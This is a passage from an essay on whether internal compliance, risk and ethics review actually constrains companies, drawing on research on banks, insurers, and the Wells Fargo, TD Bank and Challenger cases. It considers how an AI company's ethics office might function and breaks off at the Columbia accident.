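3. A company that wants to keep its costs down therefore buys only enough compliance to make a crime look like the act of one "wayward" employee.
4. Once the blame falls on the employee, the company has less reason to prevent the next crime.
5. Senior managers can then press their staff for results and ignore how they get them.
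6. So in some companies, buying compliance leads to more crime.

The third step differs slightly from Ehrlich and Becker's self-insurance. Sprinklers reduce fire damage, but a company that persuades a prosecutor to charge an employee has only moved the damage onto someone with less money. Laufer acknowledged that compliance does not meet the legal tests for insurance, since no fund or outside insurer stands behind it, but he thought the motives were similar enough to compare the two. As evidence that companies buy compliance for protection, he cited a survey of American corporations in which 78% of respondents named legal protection as the principal benefit of an ethics code. That survey dates from 1980, before the federal sentencing guidelines, and a company that values legal protection can still want its code to work.

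The fourth step is the arithmetic from the invented company, where the file reduced the value of prevention from $2 million a year to $1.2 million. The arithmetic is sound, but it predicts only that the company will spend less on prevention than it would if it had no file and faced the full loss. The company may still spend more than it did before anyone thought about compliance.

Laufer borrowed the word "wink" for his fifth step from Senator Estes Kefauver, who held hearings on price-fixing in the electrical industry in the early 1960s and concluded that top executives often "wink" at crimes by their subordinates. In a 1983 survey of middle managers, 71% said that top management knew about illegal conduct. A survey reported in 1998 found that 45% of employees said they had felt pressure to cut corners and only 37% were comfortable reporting misconduct. Middle managers have a reason to blame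 the people above them, but these answers make winking believable. They do not show that compliance programmes caused any of it.

Cox (1997), in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, used an invented manager to show how the pressure works. She will get a $50,000 bonus if her division meets its sales target, which she can do only by fixing prices with competitors. If she does, she has a 10% chance of being caught, which would cost her $1.2 million in fines and lost earnings. If she refuses, she has a 50% chance of losing her job and $150,000 in future earnings. Both choices cost her $75,000 on average, and a cautious person would refuse, because the worst possible loss is much smaller. But if she already thinks of the bonus as hers, refusing looks like a certain loss, and people facing certain losses tend to gamble. If meeting the target would also help her career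 by $700,000, price-fixing is worth $555,000 to her on average, and she no longer needs a psychological reason to do it.

Her calculation doesn't depend on whether the company has a good compliance file. The company could change her mind by lowering the target or by raising her chance of being caught. With the career benefit included, that chance would have to rise from 10% to about 42% before refusing became the better choice. Cox argued that better detection does much more to deter misconduct than heavier penalties, and a reviewer who examines what managers do would provide some of that detection, unlike a training video.

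The last step is the weakest. Laufer sorted companies into four groups by how much they spend on compliance and whether their top managers tolerate lawbreaking. He expected the most misconduct where managers tolerate it and spend little, a moderate amount where they tolerate it and spend a lot, and little where they do not tolerate it, whatever they spend. On this scheme, a tolerant company that spends more on compliance improves, moving from the worst group to the middle one. The paradox would hold only if the protection made managers more tolerant, and he had no data on that. He did show convincingly that one can learn little about a company from its compliance spending without also knowing what its leaders tolerate.

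### Courts that accept the appearance of care

Laufer's argument depends most on its second step, that outsiders cannot tell a working programme from a hollow one. If they could, nobody would pay for a hollow one. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec examined this problem in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). Cosmetic compliance means having a programme that looks right to outsiders but changes little conduct. Krawiec noted that American law in many fields, from the environment to health care, reduces liability for companies with "effective" internal controls, but she found little evidence that such controls reduce wrongdoing. She warned that the law would no longer deter companies properly and that money would be spent on programmes that do not work.

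She argued that this happens because lawmakers write vague rules and leave the details to the people who apply them. Companies fill in those details to suit themselves, with help from lawyers and compliance consultants, who earn more if the law rewards what they sell. None of these people has to be dishonest, since a consultant can sincerely believe in ethics training and also benefit when a court treats it as proof of good faith.

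The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in employment law. Anti-discrimination laws did not spell out what employers had to do, so companies adopted grievance procedures and written policies. As these became common, judges came to expect them of a law-abiding employer. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to infer from the mere existence of these measures that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether they worked. Judges did this most often when the plaintiffs had little power.

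In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help on offer. The reasonable care standard seems sensible, but a judge may accept a complaints procedure in the staff handbook as proof of it without looking further.

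Edelman studied employment cases, and judges may examine a procedure more closely after a disaster that kills people, as they did after Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream. Her research also shows only that judges deferred to employers' compliance structures, some of which may have worked well. It is still the best evidence that courts sometimes credit a company for having a procedure without checking that it works. Judges would find it easy to credit an ethics office in this way, because few have seen a good one to compare it with.

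### Whether self-interest can pay for real controls

A company acting only in its own interest may still want a review that works. In the invented case, the cosmetic review left the company $1.2 million a year better off, and the review that also prevented scandals left it $2.4 million better off. A company that already has the file would therefore gain by adding a real check whenever the extra cost is below $1.2 million a year. That cost may be small, because someone writing a convincing file about waiting times already has to find out who waits, and changing the booking rule may then take an engineer a week.

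A company that runs a cosmetic review is also betting that nobody will notice. Suppose discovery by outsiders raises the cost of the scandal from $120 million to $300 million, because the company now looks dishonest as well as careless. The cosmetic review then pays only if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Lawyers who can read the company's emails will often have a better chance than that of finding out, and former employees and journalists can expose it too.

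A review file can reduce only some of a company's losses. Leniency from a court does not bring back customers or the engineers who spent a year on a product the company had to withdraw. The larger these other losses are, the more prevention is worth, and the less the file affects the value of prevention.

However, companies often do not bear the full cost of their misconduct. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), a paper on why breaking the law can pay, gives several reasons why penalties may be too small to deter. Authorities may fear that a large fine will hurt innocent employees and customers, or politicians may protect an important company. Limited liability and bankruptcy also cap what a company can lose. A start-up worth $50 million can lose only $50 million in a $200 million scandal. Cutting the chance of that scandal by one percentage point is therefore worth $500,000 to the start-up, a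 quarter of what it would be worth to a company that could pay the full amount.

The chance of escaping punishment has the same effect. Cox pointed out that if a violation does $1 million of harm and the authorities punish one violation in five, the penalty would have to be at least $5 million to deter it. In a study Cox cites of federal sentences from 1984 to 1987, the median penalty was 13% of the harm. A later study found that total penalties nearly equaled the harm, which is still too low when many offenders escape punishment.

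Scandals can also spread between companies. If one AI company's chatbot harms children, customers and lawmakers may turn on its competitors too. A company that might suffer for others' mistakes benefits less from its own care. Kunreuther and Muermann modelled this kind of spillover in a 2008 paper, discussed by Courbage and colleagues, and found that people who cannot coordinate spend too little on prevention. In their model, deductibles partly corrected the problem by making everyone bear some of their own losses.

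So some companies will fund real controls out of self-interest. This is most likely when the company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, outsiders can see what happens inside it, and a real review costs little more than one that only looks real. A large software firm with a regulator and many customers might meet these conditions, but a start-up with six months of cash probably would not. Even the large firm has no financial reason to prevent harm that nobody can make it pay for.

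### What liability insurers offer AI companies

An outside insurer could in principle tell good ethical reviews from hollow ones, which courts find difficult, because it loses its own money when it accepts a hollow one. Some New England factory owners used fire insurance in a similar way in the nineteenth century. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, failed to get a lower premium after making his mill safer, so he and other owners set up a mutual insurer that took only well-protected factories. Inspections became part of the business, and owners who wanted cheap cover had to keep their buildings safe.

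Many ordinary insurers have so far preferred to avoid AI risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader clause for directors' and professional liability policies. It excludes claims arising from any use, development or deployment of AI, including claims that a company's AI policies, procedures or training were inadequate. A company with that clause in its policy would not be covered for failures of its own review.

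Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' promises about how well their products will perform. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian firm backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that opened to customers the same year, has written a safety standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it, and offers insurance to companies that pass.

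These insurers mostly examine the product, testing how often a chatbot gives wrong answers or whether an attacker can make an agent leak data. The start-up's standard also has a section on accountability, so a company's internal procedures count for something. But an insurer needs a history of claims to work out how much a precaution is worth, and there is very little for AI. None of these firms could yet know whether a company with an independent ethics office makes fewer claims than one whose product teams approve their own work.

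Older kinds of liability cover give little reason for optimism. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy, sell and price directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders. Insurers tried to judge a company's governance, including the character of its managers, when they set a premium. But *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007) reported that they neither monitored companies afterwards nor offered programmes to prevent losses. Cox worried that payouts from this kind of insurance shield both the company and its managers from the consequences of misconduct.

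The largest AI developers may have to carry most of the risk themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Either amount was far less than the company might need, and OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. This would be self-insurance in the accountant's sense, in which the company pays for each failure itself. It would therefore have more reason to prevent failures than a fully insured company, even if the money came from investors.

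### If a policy paid every claim

Suppose an insurer offered the company in the table a policy that covered the whole cost of any scandal, at a fixed premium of $8 million a year. The ethics office would still cost $2 million, but any savings would go to the insurer, so a company that cared only about money would close it. The chance of a scandal would go back to 4%, and the insurer would pay $200 million for each one instead of $120 million.

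If the insurer can see how well the reviewers work and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is $8 million without the office and $3.6 million with it. The company then saves $4.4 million by keeping its reviewers, the same as it would with no insurance. Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance of this kind can even increase self-protection. In a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, they wrote that insurance discourages self-protection by narrowing the gap between good years and bad ones, but encourages it if the premium falls when the customer takes more care. If the insurer cannot see how much care the customer takes, insurance usually reduces self-protection.

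Real policies fall between the two. They have deductibles, so the company pays the first part of each loss. With a deductible of $50 million and a premium that didn't depend on the reviewers' work, cutting the annual chance of a scandal by one percentage point would be worth $500,000 a year, enough for a small team. Many policies do not cover criminal fines, and none brings back lost customers. After a scandal, the company would probably also pay much more to renew its policy.

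The people in the office who prepare files for courts would probably keep their jobs, because the insurer would want their help fighting claims and might employ them itself. The jobs of those who can stop a launch would depend on whether the insurer believed they made claims rarer and cut the premium for it. Evidence from directors' insurance suggests that the insurer might give them some weight when setting the premium but never check whether they had stopped anything.

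Most patients who lose an afternoon in a waiting room because of the double-booking rule never make a claim, so an insurer has no reason to charge a company more for having the rule or less for dropping it. If the company would still pay a reviewer to argue about the rule after buying full cover, it has some reason for review besides its own losses. Even without buying a policy, it could look for that reason by counting how many of last year's objections it accepted when nobody was likely to sue.

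## Whether compliance and risk functions work: banks and other firms

Banks offer the best test of whether internal reviewers change what a company does. They have had risk departments for decades, regulators make them publish detailed accounts, and their share prices show when investors think something has gone wrong. A risk department judges whether a loan or trade is too dangerous for the bank, not whether it is fair to anyone else, so the evidence applies to ethical review only by analogy. But both kinds of reviewer are in much the same position, because they have to tell better-paid colleagues that they may not do something profitable.

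### Three lines and a chief risk officer

Companies that organise this work formally mostly use the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks, such as the managers who approve loans. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and advise and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. At the clinic-software company, the product team would be the first line and the ethics office part of the second. An internal auditor might check once a year whether the ethics office had ever stopped anything.

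The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version of the three lines model. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept its core structure. The IIA's *Statements of Position* describes boards as the main audience for the new version. It also repeats that heads of audit who take on second-line work need safeguards, since they would otherwise be checking their own work.

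Regulators began recommending the model after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and it spread fast. Huibers (2015) surveyed 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, and 75% said their organisation followed it. But Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) concluded that nobody had tested its effectiveness. They also reported a common complaint, "when there are several people in charge—no one really is", which is the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané found among bystanders. Some evidence exists for internal audit alone. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and found that managers of audited units perceived a bigger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. However, an audit may reduce the risk managers perceive without reducing the actual risk.

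The second line at a bank usually answers to a chief risk officer, an executive in charge of risk across the whole company. The post was rare in the early 1990s, but all large American banks now have one. Having one does not rule out large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both a chief risk officer and a risk committee of directors when its London investment office lost $6 billion in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. This one case can't show whether they work, because the bank might have lost more without them.

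### Do banks with strong risk functions take less risk?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tried to measure whether a bank's risk staff had any real standing. They read the filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the country's banking assets in 2007, and scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four items concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the directors' risk committee had an independent member with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average. The paper combined the six items into one index with a statistical technique that gave more weight to items that tended to rise and fall together.

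Most of the banks would have scored badly on the standing of their risk function. A chief risk officer was present in 81% of the yearly observations but was among the five best-paid executives in only 21%. In 69% of observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

The researchers compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% for the typical bank. When the index was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks), tail risk the next year was 5.4% lower in a comparison across banks and 13.2% lower in a comparison of each bank with itself over time. The larger estimate corresponds to an average fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. They seemed to hold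 fewer risky mortgage securities too, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how such holdings grow with a bank's size.

A strong risk function and a cautious bank may go together without one causing the other. Suppose half of all banks are careful, with a 2% chance of disaster each year, and half are reckless, with a 6% chance. Suppose risk officers have no effect, but 80% of careful banks appoint a powerful one and only 20% of reckless banks do. Banks with a powerful risk officer will have an annual disaster rate of 2.8%, compared with 5.2% for banks without one. A researcher who could not see which banks were careful would conclude that risk officers nearly halve the risk of disaster.

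Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose instead that a powerful risk officer does halve the chance of disaster, but reckless banks are more likely to appoint one because they need it more. With the same percentages reversed, the disaster rate is 2.6% at banks with a risk officer and 2.8% at banks without one, so the officer looks almost useless.

Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of both possibilities in how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. A bank that matched its controls to its risks should have strengthened them after heavy losses. The banks with the worst losses in 1998 did not strengthen their controls any more than other banks did, and they still had weaker risk functions over the following decade. This suggests that some banks have a careless culture, the kind of selection effect that makes risk officers look more effective than they are.

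Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of any difference that stays fixed, including a careless culture, but not the effect of a change in management's attitude to risk. If a new chief executive sells the dangerous assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year, the fall in risk will look like an effect of the promotion. The researchers concluded from further statistical tests that this could not explain everything, but they also wrote that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Their result is decent evidence that standing and independence matter, but only weak evidence of how much.

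Their measure, shareholders' losses on bad days, also leaves out most of what an ethical reviewer cares about. It would not show that a bank had cheated its customers in small amounts for fifteen years.

### Risk officers who promoted risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found what looks like the opposite. They studied banks' holdings of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, the study covered the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer used more of the newer, riskier kinds, such as swaps and credit derivatives, but no more of the old-fashioned futures and forwards.

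They offer two explanations. The first is that banks saw less need for people who prevented losses during the boom of the 1990s, so risk managers started to present themselves as people who could raise profits. These managers spoke of maximising "risk-adjusted returns", meaning the most profit for a given amount of risk. An American Sociological Association release on Newswise describes risk officers who regarded a bank's safety margin as wasteful and used derivatives to bring risk up to the permitted limit. The second is that when new laws followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, chief executives promoted these same people to show that they were complying.

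The other explanation is that managers in other departments watched their own risks less closely once a senior executive was officially in charge of risk. Pernell and colleagues call this "organizational licensing", after experiments in which people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. It works much like moral hazard, except that managers rely on a colleague for protection instead of a payout.

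A bank that planned to expand into complicated derivatives might have hired a risk officer because of that plan, in which case the officer didn't cause the growth. Ellul and Yerramilli found stronger risk functions at banks with larger derivatives businesses, and at banks whose chief executives earned more when the share price was volatile. The pattern across types of derivative slightly supports Pernell's explanation, since general growth in trading should have raised futures and forwards too. But a bank would want a specialist for complicated contracts in particular, so the pattern fits both explanations.

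Derivatives holdings are also an ambiguous outcome. A swap can cancel an existing risk, and a large holding is not itself a loss. A powerful risk officer could increase a bank's derivatives while making its worst days milder, in which case the two studies do not conflict. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before 2008 and avoided the same trouble. Pernell asks whether those officers had a different professional agenda or whether chief executives and investors restrained them.

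The explanation based on risk managers' new agenda deserves more weight than licensing, because a company can check what goals it gave a risk officer, whereas nobody measured how much her colleagues relaxed. Ethics owners face a similar pull. One who wins over a sales director by promising better products will find it awkward to argue for dropping a product that sells.

### What happened when the law required it

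The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's response to the financial crisis, gave researchers something closer to an experiment. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Many banks already had both. If risk committees and chief risk officers themselves make a bank safer, the banks that adopted them only because of the law should have become safer compared with the rest.

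Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for 94 banks in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it, which were similar in size but not required to have a committee. Neither method showed that the committees reduced risk, and they found weak evidence that chief risk officers increased it.

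*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) describes the researchers' later analysis, which extended the data to 2018. They ran 120 versions of it, using five measures of risk that included share-price swings, worst-day losses and bad loans. The new committee or officer made no significant difference in 83% of the versions. Risk rose significantly in 14% and fell significantly in 3%. Chance alone will produce a few significant results in each direction, so the 3% is not evidence that the committee or officer reduced risk. The 14% is harder to dismiss, but many of the versions reuse the same banks and years, so they are far from independent tests.

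This is better evidence about cause than either of the earlier studies, because the banks did not choose the change. But too few banks were close to the $50 billion line for the researchers to compare those just above it with those just below. Dodd-Frank also brought in stress tests and trading restrictions, and risk fell at large banks generally after the law passed. These changes could have hidden a small effect from one committee.

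The results differ from Ellul and Yerramilli's partly because the two teams counted different things. Balasubramanyan and colleagues looked for a separate committee or an executive with "risk" in his title. Ellul and Yerramilli also accepted a chief credit officer or compliance officer with duties across the bank, and looked at how well he was paid. Together, the studies suggest that creating the post does little and that the holder's standing may do more.

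Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that banks forced to adopt a risk committee did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had smaller share-price falls on their worst days but larger swings from day to day. Where members of a voluntary committee had more expertise in risk, the bank had fewer impaired assets and earned more for the risk it took. But even voluntary committees did not visibly help in the crisis. Of 61 large banks in 2006, the 24 with a risk committee did no better than the rest in 2007 and 2008 on any measure of risk or loan losses.

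They argue that this is roughly what one should expect. A small bank that mostly lends to households can judge its loans from ordinary accounts, so a separate committee adds little. A large trading bank needs one and probably realized that before the law required it. The law therefore mainly affected banks that had already decided they didn't need a committee. A good committee might also make a board comfortable with taking more risk, because the directors trust the figures. Shareholders can accept that because they get the extra profit. The same effect from an ethics office would be a bad sign, because the patients who bear the risk of a bolder product do not get the profit.

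The researchers also interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, each for more than an hour. Most described real monitoring, with direct access to the bank's risk staff, and Stulz and colleagues concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps. Chairs are unlikely to call their own committee a rubber stamp, so their complaint is more informative. They said that tasks required by regulators took up much of the agenda and left less time for their own questions.

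### Ethics programmes in other industries

Outside banking, researchers have mostly had to rely on what employees say. Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, surveyed more than 10,000 randomly chosen employees of six large American companies. They asked employees what they thought their company's ethics programme was for, and about seven outcomes, including how much misconduct they had seen, whether they would report it, and whether they felt able to bring bad news to managers.

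Programmes that employees saw as based on shared values had the best results on all seven outcomes. Programmes that seemed to be about obeying rules and catching offenders also helped, but less, and the researchers thought the two approaches could work together. Employees who believed the programme existed to protect top management from blame reported worse results on every outcome. Formal features such as a code or a hotline mattered less than whether leaders took ethics seriously, treated people fairly and followed up on reports.

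That is the most direct evidence on whether using an ethics programme as a hedge against liability weakens it as a check on decisions. The evidence suggests it does, but doesn't prove it. The misconduct may explain the opinion, since an employee who has watched her boss get away with fraud will naturally conclude that the programme is there to protect him. The same employees reported both the misconduct and their opinion of the programme, and disgruntled employees tend to answer every question negatively.

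McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), in *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality*, used official records rather than opinions to measure misconduct. They compared large companies' ethics codes, training, communication about ethics and use of ethics in personnel decisions with their violations of American workplace-safety law. Companies with more of these measures did not have fewer violations, and the researchers suggested that some programmes may serve as window dressing. However, general ethics programmes are poorly suited to preventing hazards such as unguarded machinery, so the finding is weaker evidence about violations that the programmes did address.

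Official records have a different weakness because they count only detected violations. At the invented company whose monitoring cut violations from 100 to 80, the government caught 16 instead of 10. A researcher counting fines would conclude that monitoring had raised violations by 60%. This is less of a problem in McKendall's data because safety inspectors choose many of their own visits. But they also respond to workers' complaints, and a programme that encourages people to speak up may produce more complaints.

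Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million internal reports by employees of listed American companies, using records from NAVEX Global, a company that runs reporting hotlines. Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines, which suggests that a busy hotline need not be a sign of a badly run company. Over three years, an increase of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

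Trust could explain the link between more hotline reports and fewer lawsuits and settlements without the hotline having any effect. Employees report more when they expect a fair hearing, and companies that give people a fair hearing probably break fewer laws. Even if the hotline does cause the improvement, lawsuits and settlements measure only what the company lost. Early warning lets a company fix a problem, which is a check, but it also lets the company apologise, pay someone privately and prepare its defence, which is a hedge. Both reduce lawsuits and settlements, so a researcher would have to measure the harm itself to tell them apart.

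### An experiment in who chooses the auditor

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the harm in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies.

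*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, picked at random, had auditors assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, so owners could no longer choose their auditors or bargain over the price. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to some factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the technicians' earned more.

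Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates such as soot and dust, but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. In the factories with the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems. They reported accurately where the researchers had assigned them but kept understating pollution where the factory had hired them, so hiring more honest people would not have been enough.

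The factories with honest auditors then polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most if the regulator knew their real emissions.

The lottery prevents selection bias, since careful factories could not volunteer for strict auditors. The technicians prevent differences in detection, since they measured emissions in the same way everywhere. No study of banks or ethics programmes handles either problem nearly as well. Still, the experiment is a limited guide to ethical review. The researchers changed the choice of auditor, the fee, the rechecks and the bonus together, so it is unclear which had the most effect. Soot is also much easier to measure than unfairness, and the reports went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's water and electricity. An honest report from an ethics office may have no such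 effect if it goes only to the sales director.

Directors who assign reviewers to projects could cheaply do so by lottery and have someone else repeat one review in ten from scratch. If the repeat reviewers at the clinic-software company kept finding waiting-time problems that the original files left out, the directors would know the files were as unreliable as those in Gujarat.

### Wells Fargo

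Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had all three lines, and for more than a decade its employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Branch employees' pay and jobs depended on sales targets that many could not meet honestly. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million. In 2020 it paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

The *Sales Practices Investigation Report*, which the bank's independent directors commissioned and published in April 2017, shows that the bank had plenty of information about the problem. In 2004 its own investigators warned that cases of staff cheating on sales targets had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and they recommended reducing or dropping the targets. The retail bank kept them for another twelve years.

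The reviewers lacked independence. The senior risk officer for Wells Fargo's retail bank reported to the head of that bank, who believed in the targets and resisted scrutiny of them. Wells Fargo also had a company-wide chief risk officer, but it prided itself on letting each business run its own affairs, and he had little power over the retail bank. Internal audit looked at the controls for catching dishonest sales and generally found them effective, without asking why so many employees were making such sales. Lawyers and personnel staff handled complaints one at a time.

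The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales over roughly five years but kept its sales targets. This is close to what Laufer had predicted in 1999, with the blame falling on wayward employees. A director who judged the programme by the number of people it caught would have thought it was working well.

### TD Bank

In October 2024 the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit money laundering and to failing to maintain a proper programme against it. It agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Department of Justice and several regulators.

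Banks must watch for suspicious transactions and report them, a typical second-line task. According to the Department of Justice's account of the plea, senior executives imposed what staff called a "flat cost paradigm": the budget for this work was not supposed to rise from year to year, even as the bank grew. The bank spent less on its American anti-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018. From January 2018 to April 2024, its automatic monitoring skipped 92% of transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

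Some of this was obvious to staff. After one network bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day, a branch employee asked a colleague how that was not money laundering. The colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". Internal auditors, outside consultants and regulators had raised concerns about the monitoring.

Internal audit, the third line, at least reported the problem, and compliance staff, the second line, knew what was wrong. But compliance lacked the authority that comes with an adequate budget. Staff who may object to a transaction but can't pay for the software that would show it to them have little power to stop it. An auditor who checked only whether TD had an anti-money-laundering officer, a written policy and annual training would have found all three.

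The two cases show how a risk or compliance function can fail, but not how often this happens, because banks where the risk officer won the argument are rarely the subject of long reports.

### Senior managers who must answer by name

Britain has tried to hold individual managers accountable for such failures. Since 2016, banks have had to tell regulators in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they prove that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament first planned to put the burden of proof on the manager but dropped the plan before it took effect. Banks must also certify every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, and both groups must follow rules of conduct.

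There is little good evidence that the rules make banks behave better. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks' safety, evaluated the rules in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour, but firms may be inclined to say so to their own supervisor.

Responses were more critical when the UK government asked what it could cut. According to its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a significant majority of those who answered wanted to take the annual certificates out of the law. Large firms described doing thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government plans to remove certification from legislation and let regulators write lighter rules. It also wants to halve the burden of the whole regime while keeping individual accountability.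 There were only 58 responses, many from firms that would save money, so they are weak evidence that the certificates did nothing. Regulators have already made smaller changes, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers.

Even the part that survives gives a manager a reason to collect letters saying that all is well. The PRA dealt with such a letter in the case of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The move left many customers unable to use their accounts, some for weeks. Beforehand, the bank's chief information officer had obtained a letter from the supplier, a sister company, confirming that it was ready. But much of the letter described work the supplier still expected to finish,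 and he did not press for more.

In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620. In its view, the letter should have prompted him to ask more questions. A manager who expects regulators to take the same view gains little from a reassuring letter and has to find out whether the system works.

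## Whether independent safety review works: aerospace and industry

An engineer would recognise the letter that reassured TSB's chief information officer as a poor safety case. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the people who build warplanes or run oil platforms often have to write one before anyone may operate them. Engineering offers a clearer test of internal review than banking, because when an aircraft catches fire in the air, there is little dispute that its reviewers missed something, and official investigators often publish what those reviewers knew.

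### Keeping builders and approvers apart

A project manager answers for cost and deadlines, and so has a reason to accept a thinner margin of safety when time or money runs short. Some organisations therefore give a group of engineers outside the project, called an independent technical authority, sole power over the project's technical requirements. The manager still controls the budget and schedule, but only the authority can grant a waiver, which is permission to use something that falls short of a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, according to Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal.

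A safety case requires the people who want to operate a system to show that it is safe. Britain required one for every offshore platform after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. At the clinic-software company, a safety case might claim that double-booking will not make any patient wait more than an hour twice in one year. The product team would have to support this claim with results from a trial clinic and list the conditions under which it might fail. Without this evidence, the feature would not launch.

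Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job she thinks is unsafe without first asking a manager. This allows the person most likely to see the danger to stop the work, but she still has to be willing to do so. Workers on the BP rig that exploded in 2010 had this authority, but the job continued.

### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because hot gas got past the two rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of a booster rocket. The design did not allow for gas damaging the seals. When engineers found eroded seals after early flights, they studied the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again. After that, they expected similar damage, and slightly worse damage differed little from what they had already accepted.

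The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their own rules, although many people believed they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Engineers analysed each problem, reviewers signed the analysis, and each decision looked reasonable given the previous one. Her account is more worrying than the popular one, because a company can't solve the problem by hiring people who obey the rules.

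On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They knew that the coldest earlier launch had damaged the seals badly, but nobody had done the tests that would show how cold affected them. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, said he could not put a number on the risk but knew that the cold was "away from goodness". A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to confer privately, and a senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". They came back in favour of launching. None of the 34 people on the call were from NASA's safety staff, because nobody had thought to invite them.

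### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA set up a headquarters safety office whose head had to sign the certificate for every flight. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

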